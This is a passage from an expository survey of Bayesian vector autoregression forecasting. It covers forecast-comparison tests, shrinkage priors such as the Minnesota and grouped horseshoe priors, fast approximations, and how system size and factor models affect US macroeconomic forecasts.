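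Amisano and Giacomini's *Comparing Density Forecasts via Weighted Likelihood Ratio Tests* applies the same approach to density forecasts. The difference dₜ becomes the VAR's log predictive likelihood minus the benchmark's, and the statistic is again the average of dₜ divided by its standard error. The test allows nested models and Bayesian estimation. Researchers can give more weight to some outcomes, such as falling output, but a score that counts only those outcomes is higher for any model that assigns them more probability, even if it assigns too much.

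A few quarters can dominate a total log score. Suppose a VAR scores 12 points more than its benchmark over 120 quarters, gaining five points in each of three quarters and losing a total of three points over the other 117. The three large gains make the score differences so variable that the test statistic is at most about 1.4, even though a 12-point lead means that the VAR gave the whole series of outcomes about 160,000 times as much probability density as the benchmark did.

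A plot of the running total would show this, and the researcher can also report the score without the quarters that contribute most to it. But leaving out those quarters favours overconfident models, which do badly only when something unusual happens. The score is therefore needed both with and without them, especially for samples that include the pandemic.

### Many models on one data history

Comparing ten models with a benchmark for three variables at four horizons requires 120 tests. If all the forecasts were equally accurate, about six tests would be significant at the 5 per cent level. Even with only 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 64 per cent. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent would require a critical value of about 3.0 instead of 1.96, so the tests would often miss real but modest improvements.

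When many models are compared with a benchmark, the best of them may beat it by chance. Halbert White's "reality check" resamples the forecast errors to estimate how large that chance gain would be, and tests whether the actual gain is larger. The test rejects too rarely when the models nest the benchmark. For a small set of such models, Hubrich and West use the largest of the Clark-West adjusted t-statistics. *Reality Checks and Nested Forecast Model Comparisons* (Clark and McCracken, 2010) develops a bootstrap for larger sets, which worked well in most of its simulations with 17 and 128 models.

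*The Model Confidence Set* (Hansen, Lunde and Nason, 2011) provides a procedure for comparing forecasts when no model is the natural benchmark. The researcher first tests whether all the models are equally accurate. If the test rejects, the researcher removes the worst performer and tests the remaining models, repeating this until a test does not reject. The models that are left form the confidence set. In a long enough sample, a set built with 5 per cent tests includes all the best models at least 95 per cent of the time.

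Repeated testing does not raise the error rate here because, with enough data, the procedure eliminates the poor models first. Once only the equally good best models remain, it removes one only if the test falsely rejects the hypothesis that they are equally good. With little data, the set may contain nearly every model, so inclusion is not evidence that a model forecasts well.

Hansen and colleagues applied the procedure to Stock and Watson's 1999 inflation forecasts. The set of forecasts it retained was small for the earlier subsample, when inflation was volatile, but the later subsample, when inflation was smooth, contained much less information. The forecast that repeats last month's inflation was never in the set, while the one that repeats the past year's inflation had the lowest MSFE in the later period. Stock and Watson's benchmark was the monthly version, and Atkeson and Ohanian's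 was the yearly one, which explains why they disagreed about the Phillips curve.

None of these methods accounts for models that a researcher tried and did not report, or for specifications that earlier researchers had already tuned to the same American data. The best protection is to choose the specification first, then test it unchanged on another country or on new data. However, other countries often share the same recessions, and collecting 40 new quarters of data takes ten years.

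### Results that depend on the sample period

A researcher who tries several starting dates for the forecasts and reports the most favourable one is also running multiple tests. Clark and McCracken describe methods by Hansen and Timmermann and by Rossi and Inoue that calculate the statistic for every starting date within a range, then compare its maximum or average with critical values that allow for the search. These methods can also detect a predictive relation that existed for only part of the sample. Their critical values assume a search over every date in the range, and it is less clear how much distortion comes from checking only two or three.

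Clark and McCracken suggest that a test with a single starting date use at least as many forecasts as there are observations in the first estimation sample, and perhaps many more. Koop's recursive exercise easily meets this standard, with 156 forecasts after 44 initial quarters. Starting the forecasts early makes the test more powerful, but the first forecasts then come from poorly estimated models.

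Reporting subperiods separately reveals reversals like those that D'Agostino and colleagues found after 1985, but it makes each result less precise. If a VAR has the same average advantage in both halves of a sample and a t-statistic of 2.5 overall, each half will have a t-statistic of only about 1.8. A VAR that is significantly better in one half but not in the other may therefore have had the same advantage in both. The researcher should test the difference between the halves directly, although the standard error of that difference is twice that of the full-sample average. The researcher should also choose the split dates without using the forecast results, since otherwise the choice of dates is another search.

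### Revised data

Clark and McCracken note that forecasts are almost always evaluated without accounting for the difference between today's data and the data available to the forecaster. Revisions affect both the predictors and the outcome used to score the forecast. If growth is first estimated at 1.0 per cent and later at 2.5 per cent, a forecast of 2.4 per cent has a squared error of 1.96 against the first estimate and 0.01 against the second.

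A researcher who uses data vintages must decide in advance which release to score the forecasts against. The first release suits a forecaster whose clients react to the published number, while a later one is usually a better measure of what happened in the economy.

The main drawback of real-time data is a shorter history. FRED-QD vintages begin in May 2018, which leaves only about 35 quarters by the end of 2026. Longer real-time records exist for a few series, such as output growth and inflation. Testing a large VAR therefore often means choosing between a long test on revised data and a short test on the data available at the time. Running both, with a smaller VAR to allow a longer real-time test, at least shows whether revisions affect the ranking, as they did in Pfarrhofer's tests.

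### Joint scores for a few target variables

Many studies score the joint density of all the variables in a VAR, even if the forecaster cares about only three. For a 21-variable system like Gruber and Kastner's, the joint log score is

log score of the 3 targets + log score of the other 18, given the targets

A model could score 0.05 points per quarter worse than its rival on the target variables, 0.30 better on the others and therefore 0.25 better overall. It would then rank higher on the joint score even though it forecasts the targets less well.

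The remedy is to score only the joint density of the three targets, as Koop and Korobilis do. If the forecast density is normal, this requires only the three means and the matching 3 × 3 block of the covariance matrix. If the density is simulated, the researcher can often average the normal densities from each draw, though at longer horizons this means simulating the path up to the last step. Scoring each target separately is simpler still, but does not measure whether the model predicts the right combinations, such as high inflation with weak growth.

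## Which shrinkage prior forecasts best?

The Minnesota prior shrinks each coefficient based only on its lag and whether it belongs to the equation's own variable or another one. Within an equation, coefficients on other variables at the same lag are shrunk equally, apart from a correction for units, even if the data strongly support one of them and not the others. Statisticians have developed priors that adjust the shrinkage of each coefficient to the evidence for it. Koop tested one of these, stochastic search variable selection, in an early comparison of priors, and later studies have tested many more.

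### Stochastic search variable selection

This prior gives each coefficient a mixture of two normal distributions, both centred on zero:

a ~ (1 − q) N(0, τ₀²) + q N(0, τ₁²)

Here τ₀ is tiny, τ₁ is large, and q is the prior probability that the coefficient matters. At each step of a simulation, an indicator like those in Korobilis's method picks one of the two distributions. The narrow one keeps the coefficient so close to zero that it is effectively dropped from the model.

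The forecaster still has to set the two widths. Gruber and Kastner follow a common automatic rule, which makes τ₀ one hundredth of the coefficient's standard error and τ₁ a hundred times the standard error. This rule is demanding. If q is one half, the predictors are uncorrelated and the estimate is t standard errors from zero, the odds in favour of keeping the coefficient are about

exp(t²/2) / 100

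A coefficient whose estimate is two standard errors from zero, and so significant by a conventional test, has only a 7 per cent probability of staying in the model. The probability reaches 50 per cent at about three standard errors. As in Korobilis's models, the cause is the very wide prior distribution for included coefficients, whose standard deviation, τ₁, is 5 when the standard error is 0.05.

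### Global-local priors

Global-local priors replace the choice between two widths with a continuous range. The prior for coefficient j is

aⱼ ~ N(0, λⱼ²τ²)

where τ sets the overall shrinkage and λⱼ adjusts it for one coefficient. In the horseshoe prior, τ and every λⱼ have a half-Cauchy distribution, which has a median of one but very long tails: about 6 per cent of draws are above 10 and another 6 per cent are below 0.1. A small τ pulls all the coefficients towards zero, and a large λⱼ lets an individual coefficient escape. The Dirichlet-Laplace, normal-gamma and R2D2 priors use the same design with other distributions.

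The table shows how much of a least-squares estimate remains, on average, after shrinkage. The figures apply to uncorrelated predictors, a normal prior whose standard deviation is half the standard error, and a horseshoe prior with τ fixed at one tenth of the standard error.

| Estimate divided by its standard error | Normal prior | Stochastic search | Horseshoe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% | 7% |
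| 2 | 20% | 7% | 13% |
| 3 | 20% | 47% | 37% |
| 4 | 20% | 97% | 78% |

The normal prior, which the Minnesota prior applies at any given position, shrinks every estimate by the same proportion. The other two shrink small estimates almost to zero and leave large ones mostly intact. They should forecast better if a few coefficients are large and the rest are close to zero, and worse if many coefficients are small but useful.

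### Restoring the distinction between own and other lags

A horseshoe with a single τ leaves out the most useful part of the Minnesota prior, the expectation that a variable's own recent past matters most. In a VAR with 21 variables and four lags, 84 coefficients are on a variable's own lags and 1,680 are on other variables' lags, so the second group largely determines the estimate of τ. Gruber and Kastner illustrated the problem with an artificial VAR(1) in which every own lag mattered but only one coefficient on another variable's lag did. The ordinary horseshoe shrank the own-lag coefficients too much and the others too little.

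Their grouped priors avoid this by using one τ for own lags and another for other variables' lags at each lag distance. The data then determine how much more strongly to shrink lag 4 than lag 1, whereas the Minnesota prior fixes this in advance. *Minnesota-type adaptive hierarchical priors for large Bayesian VARs* (Chan, 2021) instead starts from the Minnesota variances and lets each coefficient's variance depart from them. In Chan's forecasting exercise, these combined priors did better than either Minnesota priors or standard adaptive hierarchical priors.

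Gruber and Kastner also tested the priors on artificial data from 20-variable systems. In the sparse design, 10 per cent of the coefficients on other variables' lags were nonzero, and in the dense design 80 per cent were. The table gives the root mean squared error of the estimated coefficients with 200 observations, divided by that of a Minnesota prior with estimated shrinkage:

| Prior | Sparse design | Dense design |
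|---|---|---|
| Minnesota, fixed shrinkage | 0.98 | 1.30 |
| Stochastic search | 0.65 | 1.48 |
| Horseshoe | 0.54 | 1.32 |
| Horseshoe, grouped by lag | 0.43 | 1.05 |

The grouped horseshoe had less than half the error of the estimated Minnesota prior in the sparse design, and an error only 5 per cent higher in the dense one. It is therefore a fairly safe choice for a forecaster who doesn't know which design better matches the data.

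### Head-to-head tests on American data

Giannone and colleagues' method of estimating the tightness made the Minnesota prior harder to beat. Cross, Hou and Poon (2020), in *Macroeconomic forecasting with large Bayesian VARs*, tested whether three global-local priors (Dirichlet-Laplace, horseshoe and normal-gamma) systematically improved on this estimated version and on stochastic search. They compared point and density forecasts from small and large datasets, found no systematic improvement, and concluded that the estimated Minnesota prior remained a solid practical choice.

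Gruber and Kastner's comparison of 18 priors on 21 quarterly series mostly agrees, but adds the grouped versions. The scores below are again total log predictive likelihoods, measured from the fixed Minnesota prior with four lags:

| Prior | Score with four lags | Score with its best lag length |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota, fixed shrinkage | 0 | 0 (4 lags) |
| Minnesota, estimated shrinkage | 18 | 18 (4 lags) |
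| Dirichlet-Laplace | 3 | 24 (3 lags) |
| Normal-gamma | −4 | 19 (3 lags) |
| R2D2 | 7 | 16 (3 lags) |
| Horseshoe | −39 | −7 (3 lags) |
| Dirichlet-Laplace, grouped | 12 | 37 (2 lags) |
| Normal-gamma, grouped | 9 | 38 (2 lags) |
| R2D2, grouped | 13 | 44 (2 lags) |
| Horseshoe, grouped | 54 | 54 (4 lags) |
| Stochastic search | −55 | −29 (2 lags) |

Estimating the Minnesota prior's shrinkage raised its score at every lag length, by 17 to 27 points. With four lags, none of the ungrouped global-local priors matched this version. With three lags, the Dirichlet-Laplace prior scored 6 points higher, but that difference is negligible over 21 series and more than 120 quarters.

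The grouped priors did better, although grouping alone doesn't explain all of the gain. The grouped normal-gamma and R2D2 priors in the table also estimate how strongly each group concentrates near zero. When Gruber and Kastner grouped the coefficients but fixed this setting, both priors had a best score of 18, about the same as without grouping. Estimating the setting without grouping didn't help either. Estimating more of the prior can also make forecasts worse. When they estimated q from the data for stochastic search, its four-lag score fell from −55 to −95.

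The grouped horseshoe leads the estimated Minnesota prior by 36 points, about the gain from reducing the standard deviation of each series' forecast errors by 1.1 to 1.4 per cent. Much of this lead came after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when the grouped priors forecast clearly better. Before the crisis, the estimated Minnesota prior was very competitive, and among the priors that favour a few large coefficients, only the grouped horseshoe matched it.

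The ranking also depends on which variables are scored. In Gruber and Kastner's combination of models, the grouped Dirichlet-Laplace prior received almost no weight when they scored all 21 series, but the largest weights after 2010 when they scored only GDP, consumer prices and the federal funds rate.

### A few large coefficients or many small ones?

Economists disagree about whether macroeconomic data are sparse, with a few predictors that matter a lot, or dense, with many that each matter a little. *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, by Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021), examines this question with a regression model in which each coefficient is exactly zero with probability 1 − q and otherwise comes from a normal distribution with mean zero. The method estimates q and the variance of that distribution together from the data. A low q with a large variance corresponds to sparse data,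 and a high q with a small variance to dense data.

Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri applied this model to six well-known datasets, two each from macroeconomics, finance and microeconomics. The macroeconomic ones cover US economic activity and differences in growth between countries. They seldom found that a single sparse model was favoured. The probability was usually spread over a wide set of models, many with a large number of predictors. In their subtitle, they call the usual impression of a few key predictors an "illusion of sparsity", because a method that assumes sparsity will always find a short list. Cross and colleagues suggested that dense data might explain why the global-local priors had failed to beat the Minnesota prior.

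Fava and Lopes (2021) re-examined the same model in *The illusion of the illusion of sparsity* and found that the estimated sparsity was sensitive to the prior distribution of the coefficients, so the earlier finding of density could come from the prior.

Gruber and Kastner's estimates support this objection. They used a sparseness index that is zero when all the coefficients are the same size and one when only one is nonzero. In the four-lag VAR, the index for the coefficients on other variables' lags was about 0.6 under the Minnesota priors and 0.85 to 0.92 under the grouped horseshoe, on the same data.

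The data do little to distinguish sparse from dense models, partly because predictors are correlated. Suppose two predictors each have a variance of one and their correlation is 0.95. A sparse model uses only the first, with a coefficient of 0.30, and a dense model gives each a coefficient of 0.15. The two forecasts differ by 0.15 times the gap between the predictors, and this difference has a variance of 0.00225. If the shock variance is one, using the wrong model raises the MSFE by about 0.2 per cent, which is too small an increase to detect in any macroeconomic sample.

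This also makes forecasts weaker evidence about the structure of the economy. The grouped priors' success after 2008 shows that they suited those years, but not which predictors mattered. Gruber and Kastner concluded that neither approach is generally better and recommended combining models of both kinds.

### The prior on the shocks

Researchers pay less attention to the prior on the shock covariance matrix than to the prior on the coefficients, but it can affect density forecasts more. A system of 21 variables has 210 parameters that link the shocks of different equations. Gruber and Kastner gave these parameters a horseshoe prior in their main comparison, then tried a nearly flat normal prior with a variance of 10. With four lags, this change lowered the density forecast scores of all 11 coefficient priors by 59 to 105 points. The smallest of these losses is larger than the grouped horseshoe's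 36-point lead over the estimated Minnesota prior.

Shrinking all 210 parameters by the same amount was usually worse still, which suggests that a few of the links between shocks are strong and most are weak. A sparse prior therefore seems useful for the shocks, whether or not one is useful for the lags. Gruber and Kastner think this partly explains why their results seem to conflict with those of Huber and Feldkircher, who found that the estimated Minnesota prior did less well. Huber and Feldkircher had used the nearly flat prior for the links between shocks.

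Carriero and colleagues tested the opposite extreme, Litterman's assumption that the shocks in different equations are uncorrelated. As reported earlier, the point forecast errors were about 11 per cent above the baseline's, or 1 per cent with stronger shrinkage of other variables' lags. The density forecasts followed the same pattern, with an average log score 0.25 points below the baseline's in the first case and 0.01 points below it in the second.

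Carriero and colleagues also estimated the coefficients with the diagonal matrix but allowed correlated shocks when simulating the forecasts. This raised the average log scores, so assuming uncorrelated shocks worsens density forecasts somewhat, apart from its effect on the coefficient estimates.

### Do fast approximations change the ranking?

Most of these priors require simulation, which becomes very slow in large systems. Korobilis and Pettenuzzo (2018), in *Adaptive Hierarchical Priors for High-Dimensional Vector Autoregressions*, avoid simulation by estimating one coefficient at a time. For each coefficient, they transform the T observations in an equation so that only one of the transformed observations depends on that coefficient. They use the other T − 1 to estimate the remaining coefficients, then subtract the estimated contribution of those coefficients from the single observation.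 This leaves one unknown, which they can estimate with a formula.

They derived such formulas for three priors: the normal-gamma, a relative of stochastic search called spike-and-slab, and the normal-Jeffreys. The last gives a particularly simple rule. If a coefficient has an estimate b with standard error s, the method sets its prior variance to b² − s², or to zero if that is negative. The estimate after shrinkage is then

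b × (1 − s²/b²)

or zero if b is less than one standard error from zero. An estimate two standard errors from zero keeps 75 per cent of its size, compared with 7 per cent under the automatic version of stochastic search.

Korobilis and Pettenuzzo applied the method to VARs with up to 124 equations and found that it forecast more accurately than all the competing methods they tried. But they introduced the algorithm and its priors together, so it's unclear whether the algorithm or the priors improved the forecasts. The algorithm also treats the uncertainty about each coefficient as independent of the rest, although coefficient estimates for correlated predictors are normally correlated too.

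Gefang, Koop and Poon (2021), in *Forecasting Using Variational Bayesian Inference in Large Vector Autoregressions with Hierarchical Shrinkage*, used another approximation, variational Bayes, which replaces the exact posterior distribution with the closest member of a simpler family. The algorithm updates the coefficients while holding the shock variance and shrinkage parameters fixed, then updates each of those in turn, and repeats the cycle until the fit barely improves.

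The simpler family treats these blocks of parameters as independent, which tends to understate uncertainty. For example, if two unknowns each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.6, the closest independent approximation gives each a standard deviation of 0.8.

For a 100-variable VAR with a horseshoe prior and stochastic volatility, simulation took 3,327 seconds and the approximation took 89. Repeating the estimation at 120 forecast dates would take about 111 hours with simulation and 3 hours with the approximation.

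Gefang and colleagues compared seven priors on quarterly US data, using one lag and forecasts from 1990 to 2019. Their benchmark was a one-variable autoregression whose shock variance changes over time. The table shows results for one-quarter-ahead forecasts from the 100-variable models with stochastic volatility. Log scores are differences from the benchmark, so a positive value means a better forecast than the benchmark's.

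| Prior | Output, relative MSFE | Output, log score | Inflation, relative MSFE | Inflation, log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, fixed variances | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.03 |
| Horseshoe | 1.04 | −1.20 | 0.83 | −1.33 |
| Lasso | 0.92 | −15.12 | 0.85 | −19.40 |
| Adaptive lasso | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.88 | −1.03 |
| Student-t | 0.73 | −0.02 | 0.88 | −0.95 |
| Stochastic search | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.82 | −0.02 |
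| Jeffreys | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.90 | −1.98 |

The Bayesian lasso uses one shrinkage parameter for all the coefficients in an equation, and its density forecasts were very poor. The adaptive lasso, which has one parameter per coefficient, had the best output forecasts on both measures, but its density forecasts of inflation were poor. With 20 variables, the choice of prior mattered much less for point forecasts of output, since all seven priors had relative MSFEs between 0.69 and 0.77. Gefang and colleagues did not recommend any one prior. They also left out the estimated Minnesota prior, the main alternative in the other comparisons.

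The horseshoe forecast poorly even after they had adjusted it by hand. Its main attraction is that the user has nothing to tune, but in the 100-variable system the estimated overall shrinkage was too weak and the forecasts were bad. They replaced the estimate with a fixed variance of 1/15,050, one divided by the number of coefficients and covariance terms, which corresponds to a τ of about 0.008.

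The method of computation can change the ranking of the priors. In the 10-variable system, where simulation was practical, Gefang and colleagues used both simulation and the approximation, with stochastic volatility. For output one quarter ahead, stochastic search had the lowest log score of the seven priors under the approximation (−1.21) but the second-highest under simulation (−1.23). The adaptive lasso scored −1.14 under the approximation and −1.24 under simulation. Switching methods changed the scores by 0.02 to 0.12 points, while the gap between the best and worst priors was 0.07 or 0.08, depending on the method. Part of the difference between methods arises because they used different algorithms to estimate volatility.

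The order of the variables can matter too, because both of these fast methods shrink the coefficients of a rewritten VAR in which each equation includes the current values of the variables earlier in the order. Suppose output comes first and depends on its own last value with a coefficient of 0.4, and inflation responds to current output with a coefficient of 0.5. Shrinking the coefficient on lagged output in the inflation equation to zero still leaves lagged output with an effect of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 on inflation in the original VAR. If inflation came first, the same shrinkage would remove that effect.

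Bernardi, Bianchi and Bianco (2024) developed a variational method that applies the prior directly to the original coefficients, which makes the estimates less sensitive to the order of the variables. In simulations with several system sizes and orderings, it compared well with existing methods, including that of Gefang and colleagues. Their forecasting test used returns on industry stock portfolios, so it is not direct evidence about output or inflation.

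## Do VARs with more variables forecast better?

The choice of prior mattered much more in Gefang and colleagues' 100-variable VARs than in their 20-variable ones. A poor prior harms forecasts more in a larger system, so the extra variables must provide enough information to offset that harm.

They can do so because macroeconomic series tend to move together. Suppose each series equals the underlying state of the economy plus its own noise, both with a variance of one, and the forecaster wants to estimate the state. The best estimate gives each of the n series a weight of 1/(n + 1), and it captures a share n/(n + 1) of the variation in the state:

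| Number of series | Share of the state captured | Weight on each series |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 0.250 |
| 7 | 88% | 0.125 |
| 20 | 95% | 0.048 |
| 131 | 99% | 0.008 |

The first 20 series contain nearly all the information. The weight on each series shrinks as the system grows, so a prior that keeps every coefficient close to zero suits a large system, as long as many small coefficients can still add up to a useful forecast. If each series contained separate information, forecasts would keep improving beyond 20 series, but strong shrinkage would also remove more of the signal.

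Forecasters were slow to rely on shrinkage alone. Litterman's 40-variable model also excluded variables from each equation, leaving about ten. Bańbura, Giannone and Reichlin (2010), in *Large Bayesian Vector Auto Regressions*, showed that these exclusions are unnecessary if the prior is tightened as variables are added. They built on theoretical work by De Mol and colleagues, who had found that when predictors are strongly correlated, a Bayesian regression on many of them tends to capture the few common factors behind them.

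### From three variables to 131

Bańbura and colleagues used 131 monthly US series from 1959 to 2003, mostly in log levels, with 13 lags. They forecast employment, consumer prices and the federal funds rate up to twelve months ahead, re-estimating each model on the latest ten years of data. The three-variable model contained only the series being forecast. The seven-variable model added commodity prices, money and bank reserves, and the 20-variable model added other major aggregates such as consumption, unemployment, housing starts and share prices. The largest model also included sectoral detail and more financial series.

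The prior's tightness was chosen so that each larger system fit data from the 1960s as well as the unshrunk three-variable system did. The resulting values were 0.262 for seven variables, 0.108 for 20 and 0.035 for 131. Even the seven-variable system needed shrinkage, with 92 coefficients in each equation and at most 120 observations in ten years of data. When it was estimated by least squares, its one-month-ahead forecasts of employment had an MSFE 7.56 times that of a random walk with drift, compared with 0.67 times when the prior was used.

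The most accurate version of their model also used the sum-of-coefficients prior. The table gives its relative MSFEs, along with those of a three-variable VAR estimated by least squares with its lag length chosen by BIC:

| Forecast | 3 variables, 13 lags | 3 variables, BIC lags | 7 variables | 20 variables | 131 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, 1 month | 1.14 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
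| Employment, 3 months | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Employment, 12 months | 1.02 | 1.15 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Consumer prices, 1 month | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Consumer prices, 3 months | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Consumer prices, 12 months | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Federal funds rate, 1 month | 1.86 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Federal funds rate, 3 months | 1.77 | 1.29 | 1.28 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
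| Federal funds rate, 12 months | 2.59 | 1.59 | 1.61 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

Bańbura and colleagues concluded that forecasters don't need more than the 20 main aggregates. Their results support this for prices and the interest rate, but for employment, moving from 20 variables to 131 reduced the MSFE by a further 17 to 27 per cent, perhaps because sectoral data are especially useful for forecasting a total that adds up many sectors.

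The first column exaggerates the benefit of a larger system, because the small VAR had to estimate 40 coefficients per equation without shrinkage. Relative to that VAR, the 20-variable system cut the one-month MSFE by 54 per cent for employment, 45 per cent for prices and 60 per cent for the federal funds rate. Relative to the small VAR with lags chosen by BIC, the reductions were 27, 11 and 24 per cent. More variables still helped, but roughly half or more of the apparent gain came from using a benchmark that did not control overfitting.

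The additional prior mattered most for the interest rate. Without it, the MSFE relative to the random walk at twelve months was 1.48 with 20 variables and 1.93 with 131, so both systems forecast less accurately than the random walk, and the largest did worse than the medium one.

### Koop's comparison

Koop ran a similar comparison with the quarterly systems of 3, 20, 40 and 168 variables described earlier, and added other priors and density forecasts.

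The table shows the results using all past data. The VARs use the conjugate Minnesota prior. The last column gives results for the better of the two factor models. The first figure in each cell is the MSFE relative to a random walk, and the second is the total log predictive likelihood.

| Forecast | 3 variables | 20 variables | 40 variables | 168 variables | Factor model, 1 lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
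| Output, 1 quarter | 0.65, −206 | 0.56, −192 | 0.51, −187 | 0.52, −224 | 0.64, −195 |
| Consumer prices, 1 quarter | 0.35, −201 | 0.30, −196 | 0.32, −210 | 0.33, −322 | 0.31, −192 |
| Federal funds rate, 1 quarter | 0.62, −238 | 0.51, −229 | 0.51, −244 | 0.52, −267 | 0.74, −233 |
| Output, 4 quarters | 0.74, −221 | 0.61, −215 | 0.57, −214 | 0.54, −277 | 0.77, −223 |
| Consumer prices, 4 quarters | 0.53, −210 | 0.52, −219 | 0.52, −236 | 0.50, −263 | 0.56, −215 |
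| Federal funds rate, 4 quarters | 0.67, −243 | 0.59, −250 | 0.57, −265 | 0.57, −319 | 0.70, −245 |

The random walk is a weak benchmark here, so the differences between columns are more informative than the ratios. As in the monthly study, most of the improvement in point forecasts came with the first 20 variables. Output was a partial exception, since its one-quarter-ahead MSFE fell another 8 per cent when the model grew from 20 to 40 variables.

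Koop also applied no shrinkage to the three-variable VAR under this prior, so a fairer comparison lets each size of system use whichever of Koop's priors worked best for it. With models estimated on all past data, the best larger system had an MSFE 14 to 18 per cent lower than the best three-variable system one quarter ahead, depending on the series. Four quarters ahead, its MSFE was 12 per cent lower for output, about the same for the federal funds rate and 4 per cent higher for consumer prices.

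In Koop's 24 comparisons, three-variable VARs gave the best forecasts nine times, and VARs with 20, 40 and 168 variables did so five times each. The best forecasts came from priors with variable selection in 13 comparisons and from Minnesota priors in the other 11.

This count makes small systems look better than they were. Koop entered seven VARs with three variables and seven with 20, but only five with 40 and three with 168, because variable selection was too slow for the largest systems. The 168-variable VARs had the most wins per model entered. One of the nine small-system wins also appears to be an error. For consumer prices four quarters ahead on ten-year windows, Koop's detailed results give a 20-variable VAR a log score of −201.30, slightly better than the −201.80 of the small system listed as the winner.

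Even so, small systems remained competitive at the longer horizon, where they had eight of their nine wins. In the three comparisons they won on MSFE, their margins over the best larger system were only 0.3, 2 and 3.5 per cent. All nine winning systems used variable selection, and no three-variable VAR with a Minnesota prior won a comparison.

These figures come from the working paper, which concluded that no single prior consistently forecast best. Koop is more favourable to the simple Minnesota prior in the published article's abstract, writing that it typically forecasts well in medium and large VARs, which makes it attractive relative to priors that need more computation. The working paper's results already suggested this for larger systems. A VAR with 20 or more variables forecast best in 15 comparisons, and in 11 of them it used a Minnesota prior. It is best to check exact numbers against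 the published tables before quoting them.

### Density forecasts from very large systems

Going from 40 to 168 variables barely changed Koop's point forecasts but made the density forecasts much worse. The densities can become much too wide. In the earlier example of consumer prices, they scored −322 under the conjugate prior and −185 under Litterman's original prior. If the densities under Litterman's prior had the right width, a gap this large would mean that those under the conjugate prior were nearly four times too wide, assuming normal densities and a constant error in the width.

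The two cumulative log scores diverged mainly between 1975 and 1985 and again at the end of the sample. The cumulative squared errors stayed close except in the early 1980s, so a researcher who looked only at MSFEs would have missed the problem. With ten-year windows, which leave only 40 quarters to estimate the same covariance matrix, the log scores were −560 and −195.

Adding variables did not necessarily make forecasts worse. With Litterman's prior and estimation on all past data, the scores for consumer prices were −191, −182, −201 and −185 as the system grew from 3 variables to 168. Koop also tried an intermediate version that allowed correlated shocks only among the three target variables. In the 168-variable system, it scored better than the conjugate prior for every series and horizon.

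Ignoring correlations between shocks is safer when the forecaster scores each variable separately than when scoring them jointly. Kastner and Huber jointly scored forecasts of 11 variables from very large VARs and found that models without correlation between shocks forecast rather poorly. They described the correlations with a few common factors, which requires far fewer parameters than a full covariance matrix. Adding one factor improved the forecasts by a large margin, and adding more improved them further. When they scored fewer variables, models with fewer factors or none did best.

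### Seven variables or eighteen?

Carriero and colleagues compared their 18-variable monthly VAR with a seven-variable version containing only unemployment, core consumer prices, payrolls, retail sales, housing starts, industrial production and the federal funds rate. Both versions had the same lag length, tightness and additional priors. This gave the smaller system a better chance than the three-variable VARs in the two earlier studies, which had no shrinkage under the main prior.

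The seven-variable system was slightly more accurate on average, but only because it forecast the federal funds rate particularly well. Across the seven series and twelve horizons, it had the lower root mean squared error in 32 of 84 cases (38 per cent) and the better log score in 25 (30 per cent). Even if those 32 cases include all twelve horizons for the federal funds rate, the seven-variable system still had the lower error in 20 of the other 72 cases.

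The federal funds rate is also the series for which discarding old data helped a great deal. Carriero and colleagues suggest that rolling windows help by dropping data from earlier monetary policy regimes. A larger system estimated on all past data retains more old relationships between variables, which may explain why it forecast the funds rate less well, although their comparison does not test this directly.

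### Large VARs and factor models

A factor model can use the same large dataset with far fewer coefficients, so a good result for a large VAR doesn't by itself justify using one. Bańbura and colleagues extracted factors from their 131 series and added them to the three-variable VAR. With three factors and 13 lags, the relative MSFE for employment one month ahead was 3.02. When they chose the lag length by BIC, it was 0.52. The Bayesian VARs without the sum-of-coefficients prior had relative MSFEs of 0.54 with 20 variables and 0.46 with 131.

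The well-specified factor model was slightly more accurate than that 20-variable VAR for employment at every horizon, but less accurate for consumer prices and for the interest rate up to six months ahead. The 131-variable VAR was more accurate than the factor model for all three variables at every horizon, except for the interest rate at twelve months. Adding the sum-of-coefficients prior improved the VARs further relative to the factor model, which had no similar prior.

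Koop's factor models also did better than their lack of wins suggests. Only two of them competed against 22 VARs in each contest, and the four-lag version overfit the data, as described earlier. When estimated on all past data, the one-lag version had a better log score than the 168-variable conjugate VAR for all three series at both horizons. Compared with the 20-variable conjugate VAR, it had a better log score in three of these six cases but less accurate point forecasts in all six.

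Reviews of the wider literature differ slightly on how large VARs compare with factor models. *Bayesian Forecasting in Economics and Finance* (2022) reports that large VARs improve on both factor models and single-equation methods. *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (2024) names Bayesian VARs and factor models together as the methods that have performed particularly well. The detailed results above support a modest advantage for VARs in point forecasts, but they also show that a careless choice of lags in the factor model can make this advantage look much larger than it is.

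### Compressing the data instead of the coefficients

In their work on compressed VARs, Koop and colleagues replaced a long list of predictors with a short list of random combinations. With 129 variables and 13 lags, each equation has 1,677 lagged predictors. The forecaster keeps the variable's own first lag, which nearly always matters, and compresses the rest as follows:

1. Draw the number of combinations, m, at random between 1 and five times the logarithm of the number of predictors. The upper limit here is about 37.
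2. Draw a table of random weights with m rows and one column per predictor. Each weight is positive, negative or zero before a rescaling step. If four predictors equal 1.0, −0.5, 2.0 and 0.5 and their weights are 1, 0, −1 and 1, the combination equals −0.5.
3. Regress the target on its own first lag and the m combinations.
4. Repeat with new random weights, then average the forecasts, giving more weight to regressions with a lower BIC. A regression whose BIC is 4 points above the lowest gets 14 per cent as much weight as the best one.

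The justification for using random weights is the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, which states that a set of points can be projected into far fewer dimensions while changing the distances between them very little. Two months in which the economy looked similar across 129 series will then still look similar after compression, so a regression can treat them alike. The number of dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of points.

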